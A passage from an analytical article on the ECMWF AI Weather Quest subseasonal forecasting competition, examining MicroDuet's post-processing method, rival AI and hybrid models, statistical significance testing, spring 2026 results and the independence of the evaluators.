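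The blend probably works because using the observed limits restores the advantage in dry places, where some categories can't occur, and because averaging reduces the error whenever the two forecasts disagree. At the webinar, Lu reported that the version with observed limits clearly beat the debiased version for precipitation, and that the blend had positive skill in more places than either version alone.

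For temperature, LPM gained 0.027 over ECMWF's benchmark in week 3 and 0.021 in week 4. These gains are close to PBC's average of about 0.026 in the nine-year test. Recent temperature errors may be useful because a model that has been too cold for a month, for example over land next to an unusually warm sea, is often still too cold a few weeks later.

LPM did worse than ECMWF's benchmark for pressure, probably because three weeks are too few to estimate a bias. If weekly errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, their three-week average has a standard deviation of σ/√3, or 0.58σ. Subtracting that average improves the forecast only if the true bias is larger than 0.58σ. Debias++ avoids most of this noise by using 80 to 200 separate weeks from the past 20 years.

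Lu described LPM as "Not SOTA But new baseline" (SOTA means state of the art), and it would be a good baseline for PBC too. Guan and colleagues compare MicroDuet with LPM in the competition, but their nine-year test did not include a blend of raw and debiased ECMWF forecasts. Testing one would show how much of PBC's precipitation gain requires learning from past forecasts.

### The Fengshun and AIFS models

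CMAandFDU entered three models in autumn. Fengshun is an AI model trained on ERA5 that forecasts the weekly quintiles directly, so it needs no hindcasts to set the quintile boundaries. FengshunAdjust combines three AI models trained in different ways, and FengshunHybrid combines FengshunAdjust with ECMWF's dynamical ensemble. The team found that FengshunHybrid did better in week 3 and FengshunAdjust in week 4.

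Unlike MicroDuet, Fengshun started from Monday's conditions, because ERA5 data arrive with a delay. The competition's cut-off is Thursday, so Fengshun's real lead time was three days longer than that of a forecast based on ECMWF's Thursday ensemble. The team planned to start from ECMWF's operational data instead. It also reported two very poor pressure forecasts from FengshunAdjust and said that its precipitation forecasts were too blurred.

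The AIFS team entered three versions of ECMWF's AI model: AIFSgaia, AIFShera and AIFSthalassa. None of them uses forecasts from a dynamical model. ECMWF trained AIFSgaia on ERA5 data up to 2018, tested it on 2020–2024, and then trained it further on data from 2018 to 2024. AIFShera had the best results of the purely data-driven models over the two seasons.

ECMWF also examined three cold spells in January 2026, in Europe, Eurasia and North America. AIFShera scored relatively well in all three, which is partly why ECMWF gave the AIFS team a special mention. Three events are too few to rank models for extreme cold, but they show that a model that leads in the global average does not necessarily lead in every kind of weather.

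MicroEnsemble chose a different example for the same webinar, comparing MicroDuet's and AIFSgaia's precipitation forecasts for the week of a January snowstorm. Like the December cold spell, the snowstorm is a single event chosen afterwards, so it is weak evidence.

### ECMWF's comparison over 26 weeks

In March 2026, Talib and colleagues compared the best model of each type with ECMWF's dynamical model over both seasons (26 weeks). MicroDuet scored significantly higher than ECMWF's model for every variable at both lead times. The best data-driven and hybrid models did so only for precipitation.

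The significance test was the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the weekly differences between two models' scores by size, from 1 for the smallest to 26 for the largest. It then adds up the ranks of the weeks that each model won. The ranks total 351, so two equally good models would get about 175 each. To be significantly better at the 5% level, a model needs at least 253. One huge win can't produce that result, because it adds only 26 to the model's total.

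The test compares the models on the same weeks. This makes a small improvement easier to detect in a model that corrects ECMWF's own ensemble, because its scores tend to rise and fall with ECMWF's. Suppose two models' weekly scores each have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the correlation between the scores is 0.9, an average lead of about 0.009 over 26 weeks is statistically significant. If the correlation is 0.5, the lead must be about 0.02. An independent AI model could therefore have a larger average lead than MicroDuet and still fail the test, so failing doesn't show that such a model is no better than ECMWF's.

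The test also assumes that weeks are independent. If each week's difference had a correlation of 0.2 with the next, a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time would give them about 11% of the time. Guan and colleagues used a block bootstrap to allow for this in most of their tests on past forecasts, but relied on the Wilcoxon test for the competition. Choosing the best post-processing model after seeing the scores also makes a significant result more likely. Neither problem could easily produce six significant results in the same direction, although the six results are not independent of each other.

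Guan and colleagues write that ECMWF recognised MicroDuet as the only submission to beat debiased ECMWF significantly on all six targets. The published comparison doesn't quite support this, because it covers only the best model of each type. Talib and colleagues themselves wrote that "very few" machine-learning models significantly surpass the leading dynamical systems. MicroDuet may still be the only submission that met this standard. LPM, for example, is very unlikely to have met it for pressure, since it scored below ECMWF's benchmark throughout the winter.

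At the December webinar, ECMWF had been more favourable to AI, reporting that the average of the AI models outperformed the average of the dynamical models for all variables and lead times in autumn. The March analysis was a harder test because it used ECMWF's model, the strongest dynamical one, and tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

### The lead did not last through spring 2026

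ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as the top scorers for March to May 2026. MicroEnsemble, which headed the list in both earlier seasons, is not among them. The revised manuscript's competition results end in February, although its flood study runs to May.

MicroEnsemble reported that "an issue with input data sources" led to sub-optimal forecasts that spring. It listed the problem under StillLearning, which applies PBC to ECMWF's ensemble. A fault in StillLearning's inputs would have affected all of MicroDuet's precipitation forecast and half of its temperature forecast. It would have affected the pressure forecast only if PoET's inputs were also wrong.

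The explanation is plausible. The team had reported in earlier seasons that its automatic downloads of ECMWF forecasts sometimes failed. In April, users of ECMWF's forum also discussed long delays in retrieving the same kind of data, though there is no direct evidence that the delays caused MicroEnsemble's problem.

If the data were at fault, the spring result is weak evidence about PBC as a method. It still matters for daily use, because a correction based on wrong inputs can make a good forecast worse. MicroEnsemble has said it wants to make its system more robust to corrupted and missing data.

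Outsiders could test whether a data fault explains PBC's spring results, because PBC's code is public and ECMWF scheduled the release of the spring forecasts for 15 June. They could rerun PBC with the correct ECMWF data for those 13 weeks and compare its scores with those of the spring winners. Because the method already existed, hindsight would have little effect on the result. If the corrected forecasts still scored well below the winners', a data fault could not be the whole reason.

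Less is known about June to August 2026. ECMWF's *Register for the AI Weather Quest* (2026) lists CMAandFDU, MicroEnsemble and the European team CLINT as presenters at the annual awards webinar on 24 September. MicroEnsemble may have been invited because it was again doing well, or because ECMWF wanted to recognise its results over the whole year. The list does not establish a summer rank, and ECMWF posted it on 1 September, before the last week of the summer season had ended.

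In the first year, MicroDuet won in autumn and winter but was not among the top scorers in spring. The announcement does not give its rank for summer. The claim that it "won the competition" is therefore accurate for two seasons but not for all four.

Competition has also increased. By December 2026, ECMWF had counted more than 80 teams and 150 models since the launch, up from 42 teams and 74 models at the end of February. According to ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026), new models accounted for much of the growth in the number that beat climatology, while the number of established models that did so stayed fairly stable. MicroEnsemble had shared its approach and code on the forum by mid-October, so future rivals may also use PBC.

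### How independent the results are

Two of the PBC paper's authors are from ECMWF. Joshua Talib helps organise the competition and is the first author of the March analysis. Jakob Schloer leads the rival AIFS team and is also an author of that analysis. According to the manuscript, Talib prepared data and wrote code for the PBC study, and Schloer wrote code and ran experiments. The manuscript lists five authors as Microsoft employees and declares no competing interests.

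The timing reduces the concern somewhat. MicroEnsemble listed ten team members when it presented its entry at ECMWF's December and March webinars, and neither Talib nor Schloer was among them. They may have helped without being listed, but there is no sign that they were co-authors while the forecasts were being scored.

Their interests are also mixed. The paper Schloer co-authored reports that MicroDuet, another group's method, beat his own team's. But MicroDuet corrects ECMWF's dynamical ensemble, so its success makes that ensemble look more valuable.

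In August 2026, the competition's advisory board included participants from several teams, among them Soukayna Mouatadid, one of PBC's two lead authors; Bo Lu, a leader of CMAandFDU; and Nishadh Kalladath of the Kenya-based team Fahamu. Members comment on the rules and future plans, while ECMWF staff do the scoring. The board doesn't favour any single team, though one without competitors would be more independent.

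ECMWF scores every entry with the same published formula, which leaves little room for favouritism. ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* (2026) announced the winter results and the release of all the season's forecasts for independent verification. The teams that MicroDuet beat could therefore check the scores for errors in its favour.

The March analysis involved more judgement about which statistical test to use, how to sort the models into types and which ones to compare. These choices affect claims such as "only submission", but they can't change the leaderboard.

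The public code may not be enough to reproduce the scores exactly. MicroEnsemble could not reproduce ECMWF's official evaluation data because it lacked access to ECMWF's internal archive, and data from the public service always differed "by a significant margin". An outsider who rebuilt the observations from the public data might get slightly different scores for every team. That would matter little for MicroDuet's lead over the six centres in autumn precipitation, but it could matter for a result as close as the one with LP in winter.
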